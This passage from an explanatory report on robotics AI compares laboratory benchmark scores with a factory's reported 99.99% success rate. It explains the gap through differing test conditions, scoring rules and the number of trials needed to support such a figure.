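Simulated data and general-purpose AI models may reduce the advantage of owning a large fleet. Yin and colleagues released more than 10,000 hours of simulated recordings, over three times as many as the original AgiBot World, and found that simulated recordings could replace real ones under controlled conditions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an early evaluation in which a general-purpose model beat specially trained robot models on many benchmarks without being fine-tuned for the tasks. If that approach also works in factories, a company with few robots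 could catch up by using a better general model.

### Laboratory scores and the factory's 99.99%

Most of the gap between GE-Act 2.0's 31% on the G2 and the 99.99% that AGIBOT reported from Longcheer comes from differences between the tests. The laboratory test measured how well a model copes with 100 tasks in unfamiliar surroundings without preparation. At Longcheer, engineers had spent six months preparing the robots for one narrow job.

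Laboratories and factories also define success differently. A laboratory may stop an attempt after a time limit, give half marks for success on a second try, or count a task as failed if one of eight steps goes wrong. On the tablet line, success on a second try probably counts in full.

Laboratory tests also include far too few trials to establish a success rate like 99.99%. In *SOP*, laundry folding and box assembly had 50 trials each. A robot that succeeds in 49 of 50 trials scores 98%, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 89% to over 99.9%. Supporting a claim of 99.99% with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 consecutive successful trials, or 1,500 hours of robot time at three minutes per trial. A factory can easily collect that many because the robot repeats the same short task thousands of times a day.

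High laboratory scores can still be too low for a factory. A robot that packs 3,000 boxes a day with 98% success fails 60 times a day, and someone has to deal with each failure. A score of 99.99% on one tablet line is weak evidence of how the robot would handle a new product. A direct comparison would need the same model and the same scoring in the laboratory and the factory. One such test would be to give Longcheer's robots an unfamiliar device without retraining them and count every failure and intervention over several thousand attempts.
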